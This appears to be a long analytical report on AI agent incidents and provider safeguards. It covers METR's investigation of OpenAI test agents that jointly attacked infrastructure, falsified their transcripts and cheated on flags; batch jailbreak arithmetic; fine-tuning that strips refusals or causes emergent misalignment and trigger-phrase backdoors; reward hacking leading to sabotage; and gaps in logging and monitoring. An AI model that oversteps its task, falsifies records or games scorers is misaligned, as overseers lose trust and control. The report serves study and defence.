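The agents' behaviour was investigated by a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never used the board. But of 533 agents already active on it when the attack spread, over 90% quickly took part.

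The records were not entirely reliable. Agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. METR found commands with false recorded results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%). All the cases it found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Many transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because container resets had erased it.

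OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. Perhaps OpenAI's logs accurately stored what the tools returned, but the agents had made the tools return false results. A log outside the sandbox would not solve this problem by itself, because it would record the same false results. An investigator needs a second source, such as the network's traffic records or the logs of the system that the agent contacted.

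The agents' written reasoning was a better guide than their commands. METR found that they showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, though they discussed falsifying their commands at length. A customer investigating its own agent would not have had access to the raw reasoning.

### What METR could and could not examine

METR had unusually deep access for an outsider. Its team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, received about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credit but took no payment.

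At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps in this evidence, OpenAI supplied a much larger set of transcripts from agents that had interacted with the board. To test how complete this set was, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. An investigator who can't search a company's systems directly can still run this kind of check if the company provides two sets of records that should match.

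OpenAI also set the dates under investigation, and its agreement with METR limited the work to seven questions about the agents. These did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in extended, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. The account of the missed signs in May, June and July therefore comes from OpenAI alone. METR had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and allowed only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, these removals took out nothing important to its conclusions.

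Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that METR caught late, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. The counts of agents and messages are probably more trustworthy than the descriptions of what the agents in the transcripts were trying to do, because METR could check the counts against the board.

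METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected to the restrictions and wanted the access and editorial independence that the United States gives its transport accident investigators. Both views have some merit, because the public learned far more than OpenAI was obliged to reveal, but nobody outside the company has checked the decisions that let the tests continue. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that AI companies log all such incidents and ideally let independent researchers investigate the worst.

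### Moving the tests offline

OpenAI first responded by tightening its network rules in August, barring high-risk work from the live internet but still letting other research fetch live pages case by case. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced offline environments for training and evaluating the company's most advanced models. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the decision to a series of incidents. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) explains that the models now use a stored copy of the web.

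Anthropic made a similar change that month, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that, before the change, Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around sites' restrictions during tests and internal use.

A stored copy of a website protects outsiders because submitting a form on it sends nothing to the real site. It also makes tests easier to repeat, since every model gets the same pages. But removing internet access does not by itself stop agents from communicating, which they can do through any service they can all write to. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new environments and reports that they found, among other things, escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. OpenAI looked for these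 weaknesses before resuming its training, which is reassuring, but their existence is a good reason to keep monitoring an environment that is supposed to be sealed.

### How limits change a test result

Restrictions can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 30 of which require a live web page, and a model can solve 80% of the tasks it can attempt. In a sandbox without internet access, it will solve 56. Someone who reads only the score will underestimate what the model could do for a customer who gives it a browser. If the tester also reports that 30 tasks were impossible, the reader can work out that the model solved 56 of the remaining 70, or 80%.

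Impossible tasks can also encourage the behaviour that the sandbox is meant to contain. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but its sandbox blocked the internet, which unintentionally made the task impossible. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to break through the package store. A stored copy of the web could cause the same problem whenever it lacks a page that a task needs. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely, which should help, but it would still be better for testers to remove such tasks beforehand.

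Giving a model more access doesn't guarantee a more accurate score. The ExploitGym agents could produce correct flags without solving their tasks, and METR believes OpenAI's scorer would have accepted them. If so, a jump in the score might have reflected cheating rather than skill at finding weaknesses.

The software around a model can matter even more than its network access. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, replacing a simpler research setup with the harness and system prompt that customers get could reduce the rate of these attacks to less than 1% of its original level. This shows that the model became less likely to attack, but not that it became less able to. OpenAI did not publish the rates themselves.

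A hundredfold difference is enough to hide the problem from an outside tester. If the model attacked infrastructure in 10% of runs in the research setup, a tester would expect to see about three attacks in 30 runs. At 0.1%, the tester would have a 97% chance of seeing none. Testing through the customer's interface would therefore show fairly well how the model behaves in ordinary use, but would be a poor guide to what might happen if someone removed the system prompt or stole the model.

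Time limits have a similar effect. OpenAI gave some of the ExploitGym agents far more reasoning tokens than its customers can buy, and agents with larger allowances were more likely to join the message board. Tests of single agents also do not show the effects of cooperation. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. To measure these effects safely, a tester could give a group of agents a permitted message board inside a sealed environment and record everything they post, and would then know from the start where to look for cooperation.

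## Batch and fine-tuning endpoints

A batch or fine-tuning job starts with a complete file. The provider can read the whole file before anything runs, refuse it, and hold back the result if something looks wrong. On a chat endpoint, the provider has a few seconds at most to make these checks. An agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so anyone supervising it has to review the steps as they happen.

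### What a batch costs

Each line of a batch file is a separate request with its own label. The answers may come back in a different order, so the customer uses the labels to match them to the requests. OpenAI's *Batch API* and Anthropic's *Batch processing* describe similar terms. Anthropic's limit was 10,000 requests per batch when the service launched in 2024, according to *Introducing the Message Batches API*, and is now 100,000.

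| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Half the standard price | Half the standard price |
| Largest file | 50,000 requests or 200 MB | 100,000 requests or 256 MB |
| Time limit | 24 hours | 24 hours, though most batches finish within one |
| How long results stay available | 30 days, or less if the customer chooses | 29 days |
| Zero data retention | Not available | Not available |

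The file size limit often matters more than the limit on the number of requests. An OpenAI file with the maximum 50,000 requests has room for only about 4,000 characters per request, so someone sending long documents will reach the 200 MB limit well before the request limit. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra among the models that accept batches, so the service isn't restricted to weak models.

OpenAI excludes batch jobs from zero data retention, so when a customer with that arrangement sends a batch, OpenAI may store the job's data until someone deletes it. But the arrangement still keeps the customer's prompts and answers out of the logs that OpenAI normally checks for abuse, even if OpenAI is storing the same data elsewhere.

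### A thousand attempts at once

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 999 times out of 1,000 and each attempt is independent. The chance that it complies at least once in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, by the same arithmetic that applies to a researcher looking for a rare answer. With 3,000 attempts the chance is 95%, and a full OpenAI batch file of 50,000 requests would produce about 50 harmful responses. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts therefore gives very little protection against someone who can submit a file, even though it works well against a person typing into a chat window.

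Real attempts are often not independent. If one wording in 1,000 always works and the rest always fail, repeating a failed wording never succeeds, however long the file, while trying 1,000 wordings at random still gives a 63% chance of at least one success. A filter that detects the subject of the request might block every wording for the same reason, so sending more requests would hardly help.

Hughes, Price and colleagues measured the effect of repetition in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). By trying up to 10,000 altered versions of each harmful request, they got GPT-4o to answer 89% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer 78%. Both models are old, and providers have since put stronger filters around their best models, so these percentages are weak evidence about systems in 2026. The calculation above still applies to whatever failure rate remains.

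The wait for each batch limits how often attackers can change their approach. At one hour per batch, they get about 24 chances a day, whereas a program using a chat endpoint could get thousands. They also have to find the rare success among the failures. Another model can do that cheaply for written answers, but attackers have to run attack code to see whether it works.

The discount is attractive to someone copying a model. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese developers would fit into 320 full OpenAI batch files. At OpenAI's limit of 2,000 batches an hour, a customer could submit them all in about ten minutes. A separate limit on queued prompt tokens would probably make this much slower. Files of that size from one account would also be far more conspicuous than the traffic Anthropic described, which came from about 24,000 accounts.

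### Whether providers use the delay

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may be visible only across several interactions, but OpenAI's existing safety systems for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately. In a batch, the customer has already grouped the interactions. A provider could compare the requests, run a slower and more accurate classifier, or have an employee review a suspicious file before releasing the answers.

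Holding batch files would require a sensible rule for which ones to hold. If a classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless requests, a harmless file of 50,000 requests will produce about 50 flags, so a rule that held every file with a flag would hold nearly all the large ones. A file with 5,000 flags, or with 1,000 variations on one dangerous question, would stand out.

No provider seems to have said publicly that it uses the delay this way. OpenAI's guide describes a validation stage, which a file can fail, but doesn't connect it with misuse. The company does keep its ordinary abuse logs for batches by default, so it can at least look for misuse afterwards. Providers may also run checks they don't disclose.

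Customers like getting results in an hour instead of a day, so providers have a commercial reason to do less checking than the time limit allows. But a provider could hold only the suspicious files for a few more hours and still meet its 24-hour limit. This looks like one of the least disruptive improvements, since ordinary customers would rarely notice.

### What researchers gain from cheap volume

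Researchers who study rare behaviour need many attempts for the same reason attackers do. OpenAI and Anthropic both list evaluations first among the uses for batches. The 30,000 samples needed for a good chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 answer fit into a single file. With the batch discount, they would cost about $300 on Opus 5.5, and a million samples would cost about $10,000. OpenAI counts batches separately from a customer's other traffic, so a small research group can run a big test without using up its normal allowance.

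OpenAI cancels batch requests that don't finish in time and returns the completed ones. Requests that need long reasoning may be more likely to run out of time, and if they also tend to produce unusual answers, the results will be biased. Researchers can avoid this by resubmitting the missing requests before calculating a rate.

Batches also work poorly for testing agents. If an agent takes 50 steps using the researcher's own tools, each step needs the result of the one before, so the test requires 50 consecutive batches. That takes about two days if each batch finishes in an hour, and 50 days if each takes the full 24 hours allowed.

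If providers started holding suspicious batches, safety researchers would probably be among the first stopped. A file with 30,000 copies of a dangerous question looks much the same whether the sender wants the answer or wants to know how often the model gives it. Unlike attackers, researchers have no reason to disguise the repetition. A stricter check would therefore need a way for researchers to register tests in advance.

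### How a customer trains a private variant

Supervised fine-tuning through an endpoint uses the same calculation as distillation, but the customer supplies the prompts and answers and the provider does the training. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends a permitted form of distillation, in which customers collect good answers from GPT-4.1 and train the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on them.

For fine-tuning, the customer chooses the base model, the training examples and a few settings, such as the number of passes through the examples. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and suggests starting with 50. After training, the customer gets a private model name to use in requests and saved versions from the last three passes, in case the model was better before it began memorising the examples.

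*Preference tuning* uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. Google Cloud recommends it for qualities such as tone, where people can easily choose between two answers but would struggle to write the ideal one.

In *reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer supplies prompts and a *grader*, which is a program that scores answers. The service generates several answers to each prompt, has the grader score them, and makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A common version changes the weights in the direction

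Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) ∇ ln *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*)

where *x* is the prompt, *y*ᵢ is one of the answers, *r*ᵢ is its score and *r̄* is the average score for that prompt. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of the answer.

In an example from OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half of each answer's score depends on choosing the right label, such as "yes" or "needs review", and half depends on the quality of the explanation, which another model grades. If four answers score 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely.

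If all four score zero, every term in the sum is zero and the model learns nothing, so OpenAI warns customers that the method can't help with a task the model never gets right. The method strengthens abilities the model already shows occasionally, and a few dozen prompts can be enough.

Providers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition called an *adapter*. In the usual method, LoRA, the tuned model replaces a table of weights *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are much smaller tables. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. A provider can keep one copy of the large model in memory and switch between customers' adapters. Google uses LoRA for reinforcement tuning, and Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for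 Gemini models* lists the price of querying a tuned model as 1.5 times that of the original.

### What the provider can check

Providers openly use the waiting time in fine-tuning for safety checks, unlike with batches. When a customer starts a job, OpenAI screens the training and test files before any training begins. If the customer pauses a reinforcement job to try the partly trained model, OpenAI screens that version too. When training ends, it tests the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illicit acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category caused the block. OpenAI applies the same kind of thresholds to supervised jobs.

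Microsoft has a similar procedure on its Azure cloud. If the training data for a fine-tuning job contains harmful material above a set severity, Microsoft fails the job and names the types of harm found, such as violence. It also tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it.

Customers sometimes find the results of safety checks baffling. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer retrained a model with the same settings on a dataset that had previously passed, and the new model failed. According to a reply, OpenAI then released an update to prevent a recurrence. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another thread, users complained that OpenAI had rejected files as unsafe without explaining what was wrong. These accounts rely on the customers' own descriptions of their data, but if the same data can pass and later fail, a pass is weaker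 evidence of safety than it appears.

Researchers have shown that screening training examples one by one is not sufficient, so a lot depends on the test of the finished model.

The training file is less informative in reinforcement fine-tuning because it may contain only prompts. The customer's aim is in the grader, which scores the model's answers. Google lets customers combine up to 16 scoring rules, and a rule can be a program that the customer hosts separately, in which case the tuning service receives the score without the reasoning behind it. But the service generates all the answers during training, so a provider could look at which ones score well. If the most harmful answers consistently scored highest, the customer's aim would be fairly obvious.

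The provider can also filter a fine-tuned model's output, since the model runs on the provider's servers. If a customer trains away the model's refusals, a separate classifier can still block harmful output. This is a big advantage over downloadable weights, and it makes the fine-tuning endpoint safer than the ease of changing a model's behaviour would suggest.

### Services that leave the training loop to the customer

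Thinking Machines Lab launched a lower-level service called Tinker in October 2025. The customer writes the training program and runs it on an ordinary computer, instead of uploading a file and waiting. The program calls a few basic functions on Tinker's machines. One calculates how the weights should change for a small set of examples, another makes the change, and others generate text or save the model.

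This gives researchers far more freedom to invent a training method, change the data halfway through based on the results so far, or measure the model after every step. Tinker trains adapters for open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, and customers can download their adapters.

With Tinker, the provider loses most of the advantages of receiving a complete file. Examples arrive a few at a time, so Tinker never has the whole dataset before training. In reinforcement training, the grader can run on the customer's computer, and the customer has to send Tinker only the text and a number for each answer. A check on the finished model is also harder to enforce, because the customer decides when the model is finished and can take the adapter elsewhere.

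The extra risk is probably modest as long as the base models are open-weight, since anyone with enough hardware could train them without Tinker. The service mainly saves people the trouble and expense. Offering the same functions for a closed frontier model would be a much more serious decision.

### Ten examples in 2023

The best-known early warning about fine-tuning endpoints came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's endpoint on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The share of their test requests that received harmful answers rose from under 2% to nearly 90%.

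Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the model's refusals, though less severely. A company that trains a model on its own customer service replies may therefore make it less safe by accident, and could easily miss the change because it would have no reason to ask the model for anything dangerous.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and OpenAI's current test of finished models would probably catch such an obvious change. The test also helps the honest company, which might otherwise never find out about the change.

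### Emergent misalignment

Two years later, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported a stranger result from the same endpoint. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it by accident while studying whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the model supplies code with a security flaw but doesn't mention it. Nothing in the data concerned people, politics or AI.

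The researchers then asked the variant open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or whom it would invite to a dinner party. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised Nazi leaders. Another model scored each answer for misalignment, meaning how far it departed from human values and interests.

On eight selected questions, the variant gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Because hand-picked questions could exaggerate the effect, Betley and colleagues also used a larger set fixed in advance. The rate on that set was about 6%, which is a better estimate of how common the behaviour was and still notable for a model trained only to write bad code.

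They trained further variants to find out what caused it.

| Training data | Behaviour on the eight questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | Misaligned in 20% of answers |
| Secure code | No misaligned answers |
| Insecure code that the user had requested for a security class | No misaligned answers |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | Rarely misaligned, but much more willing to help with harmful requests |

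The most informative comparison is with the security class, where the model wrote the same kind of insecure code for a user who wanted it. The effect disappeared, so the flaws in the code can't be the whole cause. A likely explanation is that the model learned something more general from secretly harming a user, roughly that it is the sort of assistant that harms users.

The last row shows that this differs from the loss of refusals Qi and colleagues found. The insecure-code variant still refused most harmful requests, so it would have scored fairly well on a safety test that counts refusals. OpenAI's 13 categories might catch some of its advice, but none is about deceiving the user or hostility towards people in general.

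In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the prompt included the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time when it didn't. A provider that tested this model without knowing the phrase would almost certainly have approved it. Testing the finished model therefore also has a serious limit, and the provider needs to monitor the variant in use as well.

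Turner, Soligo and colleagues soon confirmed the effect and made it stronger in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. The resulting models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights, so studying it takes little compute. The results also rule out an explanation specific to GPT-4o or to code.

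OpenAI investigated the cause inside GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues identified a pattern in the model's activations associated with morally questionable characters in its training text. Strengthening the pattern made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. Providers could look for this pattern in customers' variants as well as reading the variants' answers. The researchers also found that training a misaligned variant on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore its normal behaviour.

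Reinforcement training can cause the same problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on real programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated ways, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research code 12% of the time. OpenAI warns customers that a model may learn to exploit their grader. Nobody seems to have established whether Anthropic's result carries over to customers' much smaller training jobs. If it does, a poorly designed grader could lead a model to misbehave outside the task it was trained on.

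The history of this research is a strong argument for keeping fine-tuning open to outsiders. Betley and colleagues needed only a customer account for their main experiment, and they found a property of GPT-4o that OpenAI had not reported. Explaining that property required access to the model's activations, which OpenAI had for its own model and outsiders had only for open-weight ones.

### Which models customers can still fine-tune

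By late 2026, an outsider could no longer repeat this on the strongest closed models. OpenAI's guides list supervised fine-tuning for the GPT-4.1 family and reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini, all models from April 2025, but no fine-tuning for its GPT-6 models. OpenAI has also been closing the fine-tuning service in stages, and in July 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.

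GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their fine-tuned variants shut down on 14 January 2027. Someone who trains a GPT-4.1 variant just before the 6 January deadline for new fine-tuning jobs will be able to use it for about eight days, unless OpenAI agrees to sell them dedicated capacity.

Microsoft has kept more of the service running. In May, Microsoft (2026) made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available, but only to customers it approves. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* also lists o4-mini as generally available. Jobs pause when their cost reaches $5,000 to protect customers from unexpected bills, but they can then resume, so the pause is not a safety limit. In February, davevoutila (2026) wrote on Microsoft's behalf in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that existing customers could continue training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

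Google offers a more recent model for fine-tuning. Its mid-2026 instructions cover reinforcement tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash, part of Google's faster and cheaper line. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses the same model in its example.

Anthropic's models are barely available for fine-tuning. In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, alongside several of Amazon's own Nova models. In China, Alibaba Cloud's *Reinforcement learning training* covers several Qwen models, including Qwen3.6-flash, but customers have to ask an account manager to enable the feature.

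OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its notice. Safety concerns may have contributed, but they don't easily explain why OpenAI is closing the service for GPT-4.1, which is weak by late-2026 standards and which people have been fine-tuning for over a year. Cost seems at least as likely a reason. Every fine-tuned variant needs hosting and testing, and newer models follow detailed instructions well enough that fewer customers need fine-tuning. Microsoft's approval requirement for GPT-5 looks more like a precaution against misuse, because it restricts who can fine-tune the model but keeps the service open.

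Whatever the reason, evaluators who use fine-tuning to test for hidden abilities will increasingly need a private agreement. After 14 January, nobody will be able to rerun the original emergent misalignment experiment on OpenAI's own service, or query the variants that Betley and colleagues trained there. Researchers who were already fine-tuning GPT-4o through Microsoft may have a little longer. Everyone else will have to use open-weight models. The effect is easy to reproduce in those models, but the results can't show whether GPT-6 would react the same way.

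## What is logged, for how long and who can read it

Providers store the files that a batch or fine-tuning job needs to run, and they also store many records to catch abuse. OpenAI sets separate terms for each purpose.

People use the word "logging" for four kinds of record. The last column of the table applies them to the retailer whose hosted agent marked 6,900 customers as inactive.

| Record | What it is | In the retailer's case |
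|---|---|---|
| Content | Prompts, answers and files | The employee's instruction and the 50 sample records |
| Metadata | Account, time, model, number of tokens | Which account ran the session, when, and how much it used |
| Automatic flags | The results of classifiers, programs that judge whether content looks dangerous | Probably none, since nothing looked malicious |
| Records of actions | Tool calls and their results | The update command and the number of records it changed |

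Privacy promises mostly cover content, but metadata alone can reveal a lot. A law firm's metadata might show that one partner's account sent 400 long documents to a model the night before a merger. OpenAI's terms classify account details and usage statistics as "system data", and its controls over where a customer's content is stored don't apply to them.

### What each interface keeps by default

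All the interfaces produce metadata. OpenAI keeps classifier results in the same abuse logs as content for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The interfaces differ more in their terms for content and in where records of actions end up.

| Interface | Content at OpenAI | Content at Anthropic | Record of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
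| Raw completion | Up to 30 days | Not listed | None, since the model only returns text |
| Chat endpoint | Up to 30 days in abuse logs, plus at least 30 days of stored responses on the newer Responses service | Up to 30 days | With the customer, if its program runs the tools |
| Hosted agent | Session history until someone deletes it | Transcript until someone deletes it | With the provider, in the session |
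| Sandbox on the provider's machines | Files until the container expires | Files for up to 30 days | With the provider, as far as the conversation shows the commands |
| Sandbox on the customer's machines | Whatever the customer's program sends, on chat terms | The same | With the customer |
| Batch endpoint | Job data until someone deletes it | 29 days | Usually none |
| Fine-tuning endpoint | Training data until someone deletes it | Not listed | Usually none |

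Anthropic's pages give conflicting default retention periods for chat. *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists a standard retention period of up to 30 days for business customers. According to the API documentation, Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. A customer can't tell from these two pages whether a prompt sent three weeks ago is still stored.

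The reader who matters most to an employee may be the employer. Anthropic offers companies a compliance service that holds transcripts of sessions on staff members' own machines, including sessions with its coding agent, for six years unless the company chooses another period. OpenAI's equivalent keeps logs for 30 days, and a company that wants them for longer has to download them. By contrast, when someone deletes a conversation from a personal Claude account, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

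### What zero data retention leaves out

Companies have to apply for zero data retention, and Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation. OpenAI never offered it on its consumer plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports.

Both companies make exceptions to these arrangements. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep its inputs and outputs for up to two years, compared with the standard 30 days. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can check and report them. It may also withdraw particular models from a customer's arrangement, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI's staff may then read whatever its classifiers flag in that customer's use of those models.

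A company with a zero-retention arrangement can also send data outside it by accident. Under Anthropic's older form of the arrangement, a programmer who submits a batch job gets no error message, and Anthropic keeps the data for the usual 29 days. Under a newer form, introduced in autumn 2026, the batch service rejects the job. This is less convenient but much safer for a hospital or a bank, where the programmer may never have read the contract.

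### Why one flagged request is weak evidence

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That gives 99 true alarms and 0.001 × 9,999,900, or about 10,000, false ones. The chance that a flagged request is malicious is

99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

Reviewing every alarm at five minutes each would take about 840 hours. A detector that caught every malicious request would add only one more true alarm. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help more, but even a tenfold cut, to 0.01%, would leave about ten false alarms for every true one.

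The provider can do much better by counting flags for each account. Suppose the requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each, and ten of these accounts send ten malicious requests apiece. If false alarms strike at random, the chance that an honest account collects exactly *k* of them is

P(*k*) = C(100, *k*) × 0.001ᵏ × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests out of 100.

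| Flags needed before a review | Malicious accounts found | Honest accounts reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | About 9,500 |
| 2 | 10 of 10 | About 460 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | About 15 |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | Fewer than 1 |

The detector that was almost useless on single requests now finds nearly all the attackers and wrongly identifies hardly anyone else. In real traffic, though, false alarms cluster. Suppose 50 of the honest accounts belong to security firms whose normal work triggers the detector 5% of the time. About 37 of them would reach four flags, so reviewers would have about 47 accounts to check, including ten real attackers. That hit rate of about 21% is still about 20 times better than 1%.

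An attacker who knows about the rule can open 100 accounts and send one malicious request from each. Hardly any of these accounts would reach four flags. To catch the attacker by counting flags, the provider would have to group the accounts by something they share, such as a payment card.

A provider can still count flags under zero data retention, because counting requires only an account number and a classifier result. Anthropic keeps those results for customers with zero retention, and it may keep the flagged requests too. But if four of an account's 100 requests are flagged, it doesn't keep the other 96, which a reviewer would need to tell whether the flags came from a security firm or an intruder. It also can't run a better classifier on last month's traffic after learning of a new kind of attack.

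### Attacks in which every step looks harmless

Counting flags fails if no single request is flagged. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), Chen Yueh-Han, Nitish Joshi and colleagues studied a defence against this, in which a second, cheaper model reads each new request together with all the earlier ones and judges whether the sequence is heading towards harm. With carefully written instructions, this monitor stopped 93% of the attacks in their tests. It did better than a more expensive reasoning model in the same role, and it kept working when harmless tasks were mixed in with the harmful sequence.

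That result is encouraging for conversations whose requests are kept together. But the monitor received the whole sequence in order, whereas a provider may first have to work out which of millions of requests belong together. Attacks are also far more common in a test set than in real traffic, so a false alarm rate that looks small in testing could still overwhelm reviewers. The method also needs the earlier requests, which are not kept under zero data retention.

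Anthropic used this argument when it began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models in June 2026. Many companies objected. Willing reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. The rule also hindered outside testing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions.

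### Moving the records to the customer

Both large providers responded by moving the stored conversations out of their own custody. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026. Anthropic followed on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. In the meantime, the company gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. In both systems, software scans related requests together, and no provider employee reads them.

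Anthropic's version went into public beta in November. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it writes a report called a Safety Case, which the customer's security team collects. These reports contain no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own storage (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). OpenAI's version stores less, because it saves an interaction only if a classifier refers it or a sampling rule picks it (Convective, *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*).

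| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | The customer's cloud storage | The customer's cloud storage, or OpenAI's under a key the customer controls |
| What the software examines | A rolling window of traffic | Referred and sampled interactions, stored for 30 days |
| Who receives an alert | The customer | The customer in full, and OpenAI by category and severity |
| Who can read the content | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |

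As of September, Anthropic had not said how long its window was, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. If an attack lasts longer than the window, the window will never contain all of it at once.

Random sampling can miss an attack spread across several requests. If an attack takes five requests that all look harmless, and the rule saves one request in ten at random, the chance that it saves at least two of the five, the minimum for spotting any connection, is only about 8%. OpenAI may well sample more often, or set its classifiers to refer anything slightly odd.

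These systems suit a company worried about a stolen key, a dishonest employee or an agent that has gone beyond its task, because the company has every reason to investigate. They are a poor fit when the customer itself is the attacker, because the alert and the evidence both go to the customer. OpenAI can still act on the category and severity it receives, for example by suspending the account. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention Anthropic receiving any such signal. Anthropic limits the service to eligible organisations, many of them large regulated firms, so the gap may rarely matter in practice. But an outside investigator would have to ask the company under investigation for its own logs, and would want some proof that nobody had edited them.

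### When a cloud company sells the model

Claude is available on Amazon's cloud through two products, which differ in who handles the retained data. Anthropic handles it for Claude Platform on AWS, and Amazon handles it for Amazon Bedrock. For Bedrock customers who use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Amazon also runs the monitoring, so all the data stays inside its cloud. In that case, Anthropic has little chance of noticing an attack there unless Amazon reports it.

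Bedrock customers choose a retention mode. In the mode called "none", Amazon writes no request or response to lasting storage and shares none with the model's developer, according to AWS's *Data retention*. In June 2026, however, AWS allowed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to run only in a mode called "provider_data_share", which its documentation described as provider data sharing. Anthropic's policy for the same models states that retained data stays in AWS. Amazon may have changed its terms after June, or the sharing may take place within Amazon's cloud. A hospital that relies on only one of the two documents could draw the wrong conclusion.

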